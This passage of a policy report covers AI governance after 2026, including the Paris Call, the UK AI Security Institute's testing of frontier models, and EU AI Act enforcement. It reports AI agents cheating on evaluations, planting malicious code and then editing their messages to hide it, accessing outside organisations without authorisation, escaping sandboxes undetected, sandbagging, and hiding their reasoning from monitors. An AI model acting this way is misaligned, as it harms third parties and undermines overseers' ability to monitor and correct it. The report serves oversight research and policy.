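The US government had already backed a different approach. On 29 September, executives of the largest AI companies and Trump signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. Görgen explains that it recommends internal controls and leaves audits to the companies' own boards. No public authority receives reports or can impose sanctions. The Paris Call has stronger written terms, because its signatories accept oversight by national authorities and evaluation by outsiders. A company that signed both could still follow only the White House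 commitment until a government gave it a reason to do more.

Görgen also complains that governments in the Global South are watching rather than taking part. This is a little too sweeping, since Kenya and South Africa signed the Call for Control and Sierra Leone signed the Paris Call. But rich European countries initiated both calls.

### CeSIA's objection

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, criticised the Paris Call as too weak. According to Stanciuc, the group's main complaint is that the text sets no shared limits on risk. The complaint is correct. Although the Paris Call cites the companies' Seoul commitments as groundwork, it does not renew the promise of common thresholds that ministers made there. Each company can therefore keep deciding for itself how much risk to accept.

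In his public account of the meeting, Macron stressed that everyone had made commitments on independent and public evaluation, sharing alerts about serious incidents, and the responsibility of developers. He slightly overstated what they had agreed on alerts, and he did not address shared limits.

A better defence is that limits need common measurements first, and the signatories have agreed to work on these. A government could later use them to write a standard that the companies have promised to follow. OpenAI and Anthropic also probably would not have signed a text with hard limits at a meeting that Google and Meta could ignore. The lack of a timetable weakens this defence, since ministers missed even the deadline they had set themselves in Seoul.

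Nichols adds that it is unclear how anyone will enforce the commitments, or how well they can work without the United States and China.

### Norway's next steps

Norway has done the most to continue the work. It will chair Nordic-Baltic cooperation on digital policy in 2027, and its digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, has announced that frontier AI safety will be the main priority. According to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026), ministers from the region also adopted a joint statement on digital sovereignty, out of concern that critical services rely on too few providers. The region's agenda thus includes both the safety and dependence concerns behind Carney's and Franklin's different coalitions.

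Three days after the Paris meeting, Micaelsen signed the bilateral statement with Britain. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the two ministers "committed to explore collaboration" in areas that include computing infrastructure, military AI and research policy. The British AI Security Institute and its counterpart, AI Norway, would share best practice on testing and exchange knowledge about what advanced systems can do.

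The statement explicitly creates no rights or obligations, so its wording is even more cautious than the Paris Call's. But it names a ministry in each country to coordinate the work, so a Norwegian tester who wants to compare methods with London now has an official to contact, which the two larger declarations do not provide.

| Text or meeting | Signatories | Binding force | Deadline | Follow-up body |
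|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue, Geneva, 6–7 July | None; the meeting produced a proposal | None | None agreed; Costa Rica suggested 2027 for basic interoperability | None agreed; Chatham House suggests the UN's digital office |
| Call for Control, 21 September | Leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission at launch; 21 countries a day later | None; the leaders make requests | None | None; the leaders suggest exploring an international institution |
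| Security Council meeting, 23 September | None; three AI executives gave briefings | None from the briefings | None | None from the briefings |
| Paris Call, 9 November | Nine countries and nine companies on the Dutch list | Voluntary, with some specific promises | None | No new body; the text mentions the existing network of testing institutes |
| UK–Norway statement, 12 November | The two governments | Expressly none | None | One ministry in each country |

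## Whether public institutes can test models built abroad

The Call for Control and the Paris Call both rely on independent evaluators who can find out how dangerous a model is. Among the middle powers, Britain has the most practice at this, through its AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the government's technology department. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* reports that the institute evaluated more than 30 advanced models in its first two years, to December 2025. Nearly all such models come from American and Chinese companies, so AISI's work is the best available evidence of what a government can learn about a model it does not control.

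### How a government tests a model

An evaluation begins with the developer's consent. Shepparton News reports that AISI gets its access under voluntary agreements with the major companies. The two sides have to agree on which version of the model the testers will use, how long they will have it, what they may publish, and whether the developer will switch off the model's safeguards, such as the classifiers that block requests that look like hacking. A test with the classifiers on measures roughly what an ordinary user could do, while a test with them off measures what the model could do for a criminal who had found a way round them.

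The testers then choose tasks. For hacking, AISI uses capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of data, and cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where it must carry out many steps in sequence. Testers repeat each task because a model does not behave the same way every time. They also limit the number of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, that it can use. AISI has found that raising this limit changes how capable a model appears, and even how fast AI seems to be advancing.

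Testers also have to read what a model did before trusting its score, because AISI found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. In one case AISI had accidentally set an impossible task, and the model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the testing system.

Until the end of 2025, AISI shared its results mainly with the government and the companies. It now publishes many of them. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), Canada's institute has argued that evaluators should be as open as possible about their aims and methods but withhold weapons-related test questions and details of how to defeat safeguards.

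### What testers miss from outside

With outside access, testers send the model instructions and study what it does. This can prove that a model is able to do something dangerous, but it is much weaker evidence that a model is not. The testers may have given it poor tools or too little time, or the model may have recognised the test and held back. Researchers call this holding back "sandbagging", and AISI has compared ten methods of detecting it.

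Testers with a copy of the weights could train the model further on a dangerous task to see whether a hidden skill appeared, and could look at what happens inside it as it runs. They could also run it on their own computers, where neither the developer nor a foreign government could interrupt the tests. Training records could show whether the test questions had been in the training data, which would inflate the score, or whether the developer had rewarded the model for making its written reasoning look harmless. Without these records, testers can at best guess at these things.

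Developers have good reason to guard their weights, since anyone who stole them could run the model. Some companies have still given outside testers access to more than the model itself. In July 2026, AISI described its attempts to defeat the internal monitors that frontier companies use to watch their own agents.

Institutes need no permission to study the weights of open-weight models, many of which are Chinese. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. A middle power can therefore examine a model a few months behind the frontier as closely as its staff and computers allow. This gives it some warning of what criminals will soon be able to download, but it reveals little about how the newest closed models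 behave.

### The evaluation of Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and AISI had early access to it, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025.

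The more realistic test was The Last Ones, in which an attacker takes over a simulated company network in 32 steps. AISI estimates that this would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts, and completed an average of 22 steps per attempt. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

Ten attempts is a small sample, so a model that succeeds three times could have a true success rate anywhere from about 11 to 60 percent. A single success is still enough to support the main finding, that the attack is possible. A bigger limitation is that the simulated network had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had been given access, but AISI could not tell whether the model would succeed against good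 defences. The model also failed to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial control systems. It got stuck on the ordinary IT sections, so the failure reveals little about its skill with industrial equipment.

AISI had to revise this picture within about a month. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. AISI also shortened its estimate of how long AI's cyber capabilities take to double, from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster trend. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that sharply rising computing costs are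 also putting pressure on outside testers.

Even so, the Mythos work strongly supports the view that middle powers can build shared tests now. With the developer's cooperation, a foreign government measured a dangerous skill in a new model and explained what the measurement did not cover.

### The incident of July 2026

AISI's own testing also created a risk to the public. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a comparison of two cyber ranges, in which staff made 122 runs with seven models. The agents had open internet access to fetch the tools a human attacker would have, and AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. On 28 July AISI's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from, and staff stopped every run within an hour.

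They then reviewed the records and counted 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about a fifth), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

Most of the actions were part of one long effort to get malicious code into a public software project. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. One agent also left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them.

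The institute accepts some blame. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and the runs had no live monitoring. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that it could solve the task only by going beyond its intended scope, but in others an agent with correct instructions misbehaved too. AISI cannot yet say when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, or how likely the same behaviour is elsewhere. The one-in-five figure comes from an unusual test with the safeguards off, so it does not show how Mythos 5 treats ordinary customers.

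After the incident, AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI reports that it resumed most evaluation work around the start of October, after tightening internet access, adding live monitoring and changing how it designs tests. So for about two months, the most experienced tester among the middle powers could not run its most dangerous tests. A newer institute would presumably need the same precautions before running such tests.

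### Models that are harder to monitor

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines the monitorability of an AI system as how well people can tell what it is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how AI might become harder to oversee. By 2 December AISI had test results, and Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

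According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing out any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving particular content out of their written reasoning when testers told them to, but they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

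In another experiment, AISI tested whether models could escape a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can reach. A monitor checked their actions but did not read their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alert in 45 percent of the attempts it made, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. But it refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so about one run in six ended in an undetected escape. AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with the safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

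Models often seem to recognise when they are being tested. In a separate test before release, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96 percent of runs. If a model behaves well when it suspects a test, that is weak evidence of how it will behave with a customer. The testers knew about the suspicion only because they could read the model's reasoning. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, an institute with outside access will learn less from each test and will need the weights more.

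Google DeepMind also acknowledged that its Gemini 4 Argon model was less monitorable than earlier versions, and OpenAI reported a marked decline in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where a model needs long reasoning to do harm or cannot easily hide it, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse on its own.

AISI also tested a newer model under the code name DERWENT, without disclosing its developer. The model escaped unnoticed in 32 percent of its attempts. Readers abroad can learn that such a model exists, but a government cannot use the result to decide whether to buy a particular product.

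### The international network

AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* dates the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States; China is not a member. According to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, with the United Kingdom as coordinator. AISI presents the change as a new focus on the science of evaluation. The US government had already removed "safety" from the name of its own institute, now called CAISI.

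The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has run three joint exercises, which its members designed to improve their methods rather than to judge whether a model was safe. In the first, a pilot in November 2024, members documented how they tested a model so that they could see how differences in method affected the results. They also ran the tests on two software platforms, Moonshot and Inspect, to find out how well the tools worked together.

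Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise, in February 2025. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes it as a test of how well models follow safety rules in different languages. This work suits a network because a British tester may not notice that a refusal in Swahili or Korean is less firm than the English one.

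In the third exercise, published in July 2025, the members tested agents. Singapore led tests in nine languages on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the cybersecurity tests. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Because testing agents was so new, the members focused more on problems of method than on the scores.

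This work led to the guide that Kendall had promised, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The members completed it in July 2026. It covers how to choose tests, which settings and scoring rules must match before comparing two results, how to get a model to perform at its best, and what records to keep. The members finished this first guide about twenty months after founding the network, which is slow compared with AISI's estimates of how fast cyber capabilities double. They plan to cover agents next, the kind of system behind the July incidents. They have not agreed on what result would count as a failure.

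The American role has become less clear. The published lists of participants in the second and third exercises do not name the United States, although the list for the third may be incomplete. The United States remains a member. In July 2026, weeks after the order against Anthropic, CAISI and AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading American models at hacking. That same month CAISI's director resigned after three months in the job (Stanciuc, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 2026). By November the centre still had no permanent head, had stopped publishing its research, and had staff reporting to the White House (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Other countries can no longer count on the centre to publish independent assessments of American models.

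### Four public bodies compared

| Body | Where it sits | Role in joint testing | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Technology department | Coordinates the network; led the 2025 cybersecurity tests | None; access is voluntary |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Industry department | Took part in the 2025 exercises; wrote on what evaluators should disclose | None |
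| Japan AI Safety Institute | A public IT agency | Helped lead the 2025 language tests | None |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | Helped run the 2025 cybersecurity tests | Can demand information, test models and restrict their sale |

The institutes' funding and staffing are harder to compare than their powers. Britain started the taskforce that became AISI with £100 million in 2023, and AISI had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024. Canada's new strategy includes C$50 million, roughly equal to the £27 million that AISI and its partners have raised for a single programme of research grants. A headcount for the EU's AI Office would overstate its testing capacity, because the office also writes guidance and enforces the AI Act.

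Britain therefore has the strongest testing experience, while the EU, which it has left, has the strongest legal powers. Schwab and colleagues found a similar pattern among the governments they studied. Those that deal with the models themselves, and not just with products built on them, tend to build the capacity to observe models instead of placing duties on developers. No jurisdiction in the study outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer.

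### Who can refuse access

A developer can refuse testing before release by not renewing its agreement with AISI. AISI could then test the model as a customer once it went on sale, but it would have to work with the safeguards on and would learn of any danger only after the public was exposed to it. If the developer kept the model for internal use, AISI could not test it.

Companies do have reasons to cooperate, since they get free work from specialists and can tell customers that a government has examined their product. Google DeepMind signed a new research agreement with AISI in December 2025, and Microsoft began a collaboration in May 2026. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says the time AISI's testers needed to find a general way round a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of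 models. Companies might have made some of this improvement without AISI's help, and testers could still get round the safety rules of every system they tested in some way.

An institute that depends on goodwill might be tempted to soften its findings. AISI's public record gives little sign of this so far, though outsiders cannot see what it agreed to leave out. AISI named Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in its incident report, and in September it published a finding that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

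The US government can also block access, even when the developer is willing to grant it. On its face, the June order against Anthropic covered British civil servants. In *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Egan (2026), a former legal adviser to the State Department and the National Security Council, calls the controls "unprecedented". Key (2026), in *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain*, worried that repeated blocks would leave British technology companies a step behind. Such blocks could also leave British testers behind. It is unclear whether AISI kept any access to Mythos 5 while the order was in force, but it was testing the model by 25 July.

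### What follows a bad result

AISI cannot delay a release. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), which AISI published, says that it is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". After the first Mythos tests, AISI advised organisations to install security updates and control access to their systems. This is good advice, but it relies on potential victims to protect themselves. Anthropic itself decided that Mythos was too powerful for general release. If it had decided to release the model, AISI could have warned ministers and the public but could not have stopped it.

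France's evaluation institute recommends that testers with limited resources first work out which decision a test will inform and what result would change that decision. Few governments have done this for frontier models. A minister who received AISI's finding that a model completed a network attack in three of ten attempts would have no agreed rule for deciding whether to stop buying the model, ask for stronger safeguards or do nothing.

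### Whether pooling would help

Pooling would let institutes specialise, and another institute could take over some tests if an incident stopped AISI again. Britain has begun to make such arrangements. It agreed in May 2026 to share research findings with Australia's institute, and issued a joint statement with Germany in June. The repository promised in the Paris Call could give smaller countries the results.

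A coalition would do less for access, because ten institutes would still depend on the same few companies and on the US government. A joint agreement might make refusal more embarrassing. But every extra institute with access to an unreleased model is another place secrets could leak from, so a company might offer the group less access than it now offers Britain.

If AISI passed its results to the EU's AI Office, a bad result could have legal consequences, but Britain might also lose its access to companies' models. Companies let AISI switch off their safeguards partly because it is not a regulator, and a developer that expected a regulator to see the findings could withhold its next model from AISI until release.

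## Whether laws made outside the United States reach frontier developers

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to stop companies from selling a dangerous model in the EU, a power AISI lacks. Most of the companies it might have to stop are American. If they changed their models to satisfy the EU, people in Canada or Kenya would benefit too. If they changed only their paperwork, other countries would gain little from the European law and might need laws of their own.

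### The Brussels effect

The Brussels effect is the spread of EU rules abroad that occurs because firms find it cheaper to follow them everywhere than to run separate versions for different markets. The usual example is the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. According to The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, many multinational firms thought it more efficient to adopt GDPR-style standards everywhere than to manage different privacy rules in each country. A company that had rebuilt its databases to delete a German customer's records on request had little reason to keep a second system for Brazilians.

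Joel Christoph doubts that most AI rules will spread this way. As Schwab and colleagues summarise his argument, a developer can sell the same model everywhere and vary only the documents, with detailed risk assessments for Europe and the bare minimum elsewhere. Keeping two sets of documents costs little because the main expense, building the model, has already been paid. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, where reducing a risk may eventually mean changing the model itself. Even then, he thinks European requirements will shape companies' behaviour only if the EU specifies them early enough.

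Iradukunda disagrees, arguing that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice, a guide to complying with the AI Act, all apply to the model rather than the products built on it. Customising a model for each market would cost too much, so companies that sign the code would follow it everywhere.

If Christoph is right, a stricter European rule will lead developers to file more documentation with EU regulators but won't change the model Canadians use. Canadian officials might not even see that documentation. If Iradukunda is right, Canadians will get a safer model without Canada passing a law, though their government will have had no say in what counts as safe. The clearest test, which nobody has yet had the chance to run, would be to compare the European and American versions of the same model after the EU alone imposed an expensive safety requirement.

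Each side is probably right about some of the measures. If a company guards a model's weights better to satisfy the EU, it protects everyone, because a thief could use a stolen copy anywhere. If testing for a European report reveals a dangerous flaw, the company knows about it before it sells the model in Canada. But the classifiers that block dangerous requests run alongside the model, and developers already switch them off for AISI's tests, so a company could make them stricter only for European customers.

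Companies can also respond by releasing models later in Europe. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, expects that some of the most advanced models may reach the EU a few weeks after other markets while firms finish their compliance work. This delay would not make the models safer for people elsewhere.

Safety reports written for the EU could also be useful abroad if companies wrote them with other regulators in mind. Christoph (2026), in *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, imagines a compliance team preparing its first report under the code, which it could write for Europe alone or in a form that regulators elsewhere could also interpret and accept. A middle power could make the more widely usable report more attractive to companies by accepting it in place of one of its own.

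### What companies have changed so far

The most visible change is to labelling. Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026) reports that Anthropic will watermark text from future Claude models to comply with the Act. Software will be able to detect the watermark, but readers will not notice it. If it also appears in text written for Canadians, a European rule will have changed what the model produces outside Europe. OpenAI is also publishing summaries of its training data. Neither change makes a model worse at hacking, so they are weak evidence about the code's safety measures.

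Broader data suggest a small effect. *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (Hajdari 2026) describes an analysis of 2,973 companies by the Thomson Reuters Foundation. Only 13 percent of them have a formal AI governance framework, and about half of those refer to the Act. Of the companies that mention the Act in their governance disclosures, 47 percent are headquartered outside the EU, which amounts to roughly a hundred companies, or 3 percent of the sample. The foundation calls the effect "not yet broad-based". Many of these non-EU companies sell in Europe, where the Act may bind them anyway, and mentioning a law does not show that a company has changed a product.

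Few governments have copied the EU's AI Act, which member governments called "ground-breaking" when they approved it in 2024 (Crum 2025, *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*). A study by the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) found that Peru has two AI laws along European lines, but that the only other similar frameworks were drafts in Canada and Brazil. Canada's draft is now dead, and Brazil's has been before the legislature for more than three years.

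### What the EU requires of frontier developers

The AI Act has basic rules for all general-purpose models and stricter ones for those that may pose systemic risk. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains that the basic rules require every developer to document its model for the authorities and for companies that build on it. Developers must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content they used in training.

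Developers of the most capable models must also evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They must assess and reduce large-scale risks, such as help with chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. They must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", a phrase that sets no deadline. Schwab and colleagues point out that the Act does not require anyone outside the company to take part in the tests.

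The code of practice explains how to meet these duties. Independent experts, including Bengio, drafted it, and the Commission endorsed it in 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI signed all of it, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, so it must still obey the Act but has to show its compliance another way. Iradukunda's argument therefore doesn't cover Meta, one of the largest American developers.

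Companies may use the code as evidence that they comply, but signing it does not create a legal presumption of compliance. Only an official European technical standard does that, and none yet exists for general-purpose models. The law firm Slaughter and May says many of the issues that matter most to AI providers are still unclear.

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. It can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its yearly sales, which would be up to €600 million for a developer with yearly sales of €20 billion. Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer at Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that a company can also be liable for refusing an information request, giving misleading answers or blocking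 an evaluation.

The EU asked Anthropic for access to its Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June. If a developer delayed in the same way now, the European Commission could fine it. An implementing regulation that took effect on 10 August covers how developers must provide access, how the Commission chooses independent experts and how a company can defend itself. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) reproduces the regulation.

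The AI Office has fewer specialists than its powers might suggest. Pisonero Hernández of Agence Europe reports that 40 of its 140 staff work on AI safety. It can draw on a panel of 60 independent scientists and on outside contractors, including METR, which advises on measuring loss-of-control risk. The July *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* announced that the EU would build up its own testing capacity, especially for cybersecurity, by 2027. Until then, the office will depend heavily on outsiders to judge whether a developer's answers are adequate.

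### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The first serious test of these powers concerns the agents that escaped in the summer. OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. According to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, the Commission was already talking to both companies on 31 July, two days before it could compel them to answer.

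By early September the Commission had begun sending formal requests for information to selected developers. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the Commission did not name them. On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) explains that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office considered the documents insufficient. The office asked about external evaluation, how the companies monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether the companies ran their models in environments that the models could not escape from.

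The European Commission has not yet opened a formal investigation into OpenAI or Anthropic, fined either company or restricted any of their models. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing proceedings against both companies, which could begin in December or slip to January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had asked for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission also wants to know whether the agents hit any organisations based in the EU.

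The main legal obstacle is the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. Both incidents happened during tests, so several lawyers think the Act doesn't reach them. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines that as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. An agent that was supposed to stay in a simulated network and got out doesn't fit that definition well.

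According to the people who spoke to Bloomberg, officials could also treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. This is more plausible if the company later sold the same model in Europe, because the Commission could then ask whether the company's risk assessment accounted for the escape. The companies may reply that a law on products cannot govern an experiment. They may also argue that the Commission cannot fine them for what they did before 2 August, although their duties under the Act had applied for a year by then.

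A company that successfully argued that its work fell under the research exemption in the EU's AI Act would still have to test its models before selling them in Europe. But the Act would cover little of what happened inside the company before then, including tests that could harm outsiders. This would leave the same gap as the European treaty on AI, which also exempts research. The European Commission does seem to take the danger seriously. It reports that its scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss-of-control incidents, the monitoring of models and AI that improves itself.

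### Twenty jurisdictions compared

Schwab and colleagues' mapping, published in August 2026, is the best evidence on whether other middle powers could fill such gaps. It covers the EU and 19 countries: four in Europe (Britain, France, Germany and Switzerland), four in the Americas (Canada, Brazil, Chile and Peru), six in Asia and the Pacific (Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, India and Australia), three in Africa (Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa) and two in the Middle East (Israel and the United Arab Emirates). The researchers chose them to represent every major region, and partly because they could read the languages. They then scored each country on measures such as economic weight, defence, computing and diplomacy to check that the sample covered a wide range. France scored highest, at 8.15 out of 10, and Kenya lowest, at 3.42.

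The researchers searched official sources for laws, guidance, strategies and bills issued by 30 July 2026. They kept the 101 documents that either defined general-purpose AI, or a recognised type of it such as generative AI, or responded to risks specific to such models. They then divided these documents into individual provisions and sorted them into four areas: assessing large-scale risks; evaluating and verifying models; prohibiting uses or capabilities and monitoring for breaches; and reporting serious incidents. For each provision, they recorded who had to act, how binding the duty was and the consequences of ignoring it.

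The result was 382 provisions and 205 "confirmed absences", cases where a completed search found no rule. Recording absences lets readers distinguish a country without a rule from one that nobody checked. Anthropic's Claude helped extract about 80 percent of the records, including nearly a hundred from translated texts. A researcher checked each one against the original document, and outside experts reviewed the findings for every jurisdiction.

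The sample is not random, so its percentages do not describe middle powers in general. The researchers excluded defence and national security, where many rules are secret, along with court rulings and most voluntary promises by companies. They studied what documents require, not what companies do. Provision counts measure how much a government has written, which may have little to do with how strict it is. The EU's strong results need particular caution because the researchers built their framework partly from the AI Act and then used it to assess the Act.

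Even so, most governments in the sample have addressed most of the subject without creating many legal duties. Only 85 of the 382 provisions, or 22 percent, are in binding law. The EU has 26 of these and Brazil 18, while ten jurisdictions have none. The paper's abstract counts sixteen jurisdictions with provisions in at least three of the four areas, and its conclusion counts fifteen, a majority either way. The difference may come from Taiwan, which has evaluation rules in the summary table but none according to the text.

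Of the 127 prohibitions, 90 forbid a use of AI, such as making sexual images of children, and only 24 target something a system can do. A government can test for a capability before release, but it can punish a forbidden use only after someone has attempted it. Of the 39 absolute bans, 27 include no way to detect violations. Fewer than a quarter of the provisions on assessing risk require anyone to share the result with a named authority.

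The paper finds that only the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers, but it also counts Article 30 of South Korea's AI law as a binding evaluation provision that applies to whoever built the model. It is safer to say that the EU has the only clear duty of this kind and South Korea may have another. There is no such doubt about incident reporting, for which the paper found no binding duty on model developers outside the EU.

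Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have drafted bills that would create binding duties for developers, but none has passed. Two Chilean experts did not expect their country's bill to advance in its present form. Switzerland has hardly any rules for these models, which an expert reviewer attributed to its reliance on the reach of the EU's AI Act. That is a reasonable way to save effort, but it leaves Switzerland exposed if the European Commission lacks the power to enforce the Act or decides not to.

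### South Korea, Japan, Britain and Canada

South Korea has gone furthest on its own. Its AI Framework Act, promulgated in January 2025, and a decree of January 2026 require AI businesses, including both companies that develop models and companies that use them, to assess and manage risks. The strictest duties apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Schwab and colleagues estimate that no South Korean developer had trained a model above that threshold by the end of July, so for now those duties can apply only to foreign companies. South Korea is therefore a second test of whether a middle power can regulate models built elsewhere.

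The Korean law is less specific than the EU's about extreme dangers. It covers critical infrastructure, public health, fundamental rights and financial stability, but does not mention weapons of mass destruction or loss of control. It also has no system for reporting serious incidents. Under separate voluntary guidelines, financial companies should tell their supervisor immediately if an AI incident could threaten the wider financial system. In the summer the government was consulting on a further notice for operators of the largest models, which might fill part of the gap.

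Japan relies on guidance. Schwab and colleagues found 25 Japanese provisions on general-purpose AI, none of them in binding law. A Japanese expert told them that telecoms companies had understood from a guideline which suppliers to avoid, even though it did not name any. This kind of pressure works on companies that need the government's goodwill. An American developer that sells to Japanese consumers but wants no public contracts has less reason to worry about it.

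Britain has 44 AI provisions in sixteen documents, more than any country in the study except Australia. Twelve are binding, all in the Online Safety Act 2023 and the Crime and Policing Act 2026, and none of the twelve places a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model. In its only active provision on incident reporting, Britain asks companies to have reporting procedures but doesn't ask them to report any incidents. AISI can therefore discover a serious danger in a model even though British AI law doesn't require the developer to disclose it.

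Canada has a voluntary code and a small amount of binding law, but none of that law requires developers to assess, test or report on their models. Canada could change this without copying the whole EU AI Act, for example by requiring any company that sends a safety report to the EU to send the same report to Canada's safety institute. This would add little work for the company, and the institute would no longer have to rely on companies to share the information voluntarily.

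### Whether the EU will give way

Leicht thinks the EU's rules matter less than they seem to, because he expects the EU to back down once enforcement hurts developers and they bring in the US government. He concedes that the safety chapter of the code is a very effective way to carry out the Act, but he is unsure that the EU has gained much more transparency than California's Senate Bill 53 provides.

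Leicht wrote before the Commission's new powers began, and some later events count against him. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as those in education and migration, until December 2027 or later, but it kept to its August date for frontier models. It demanded answers from American developers within weeks, even though President Trump had threatened tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion under a different law in July. The comparison with California also looks weaker now. That state's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which a large developer would hardly notice, while the Commission can inspect a model or take it off the market.

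But Leicht predicted that the EU would retreat from burdensome enforcement, and so far none of its enforcement has been burdensome, since answering questions takes only some of a company's lawyers' time. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Bertuzzi that Washington might treat real enforcement as an attack on American commercial interests. The Commission has not yet made a decision that would show whether he and Leicht are right, such as delaying the European release of a profitable model until its developer adds safeguards.

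Leicht's argument also depends on developers wanting American help. OpenAI told Euronews that it would keep working with the Commission on the Act, and Anthropic has said it would accept a government power to block unsafe releases if a fair process governed it. Companies may cooperate less when they face a large fine, but they also want European customers to trust them. Meta, which refused even to sign the code, seems more likely to resist in the way Leicht describes.

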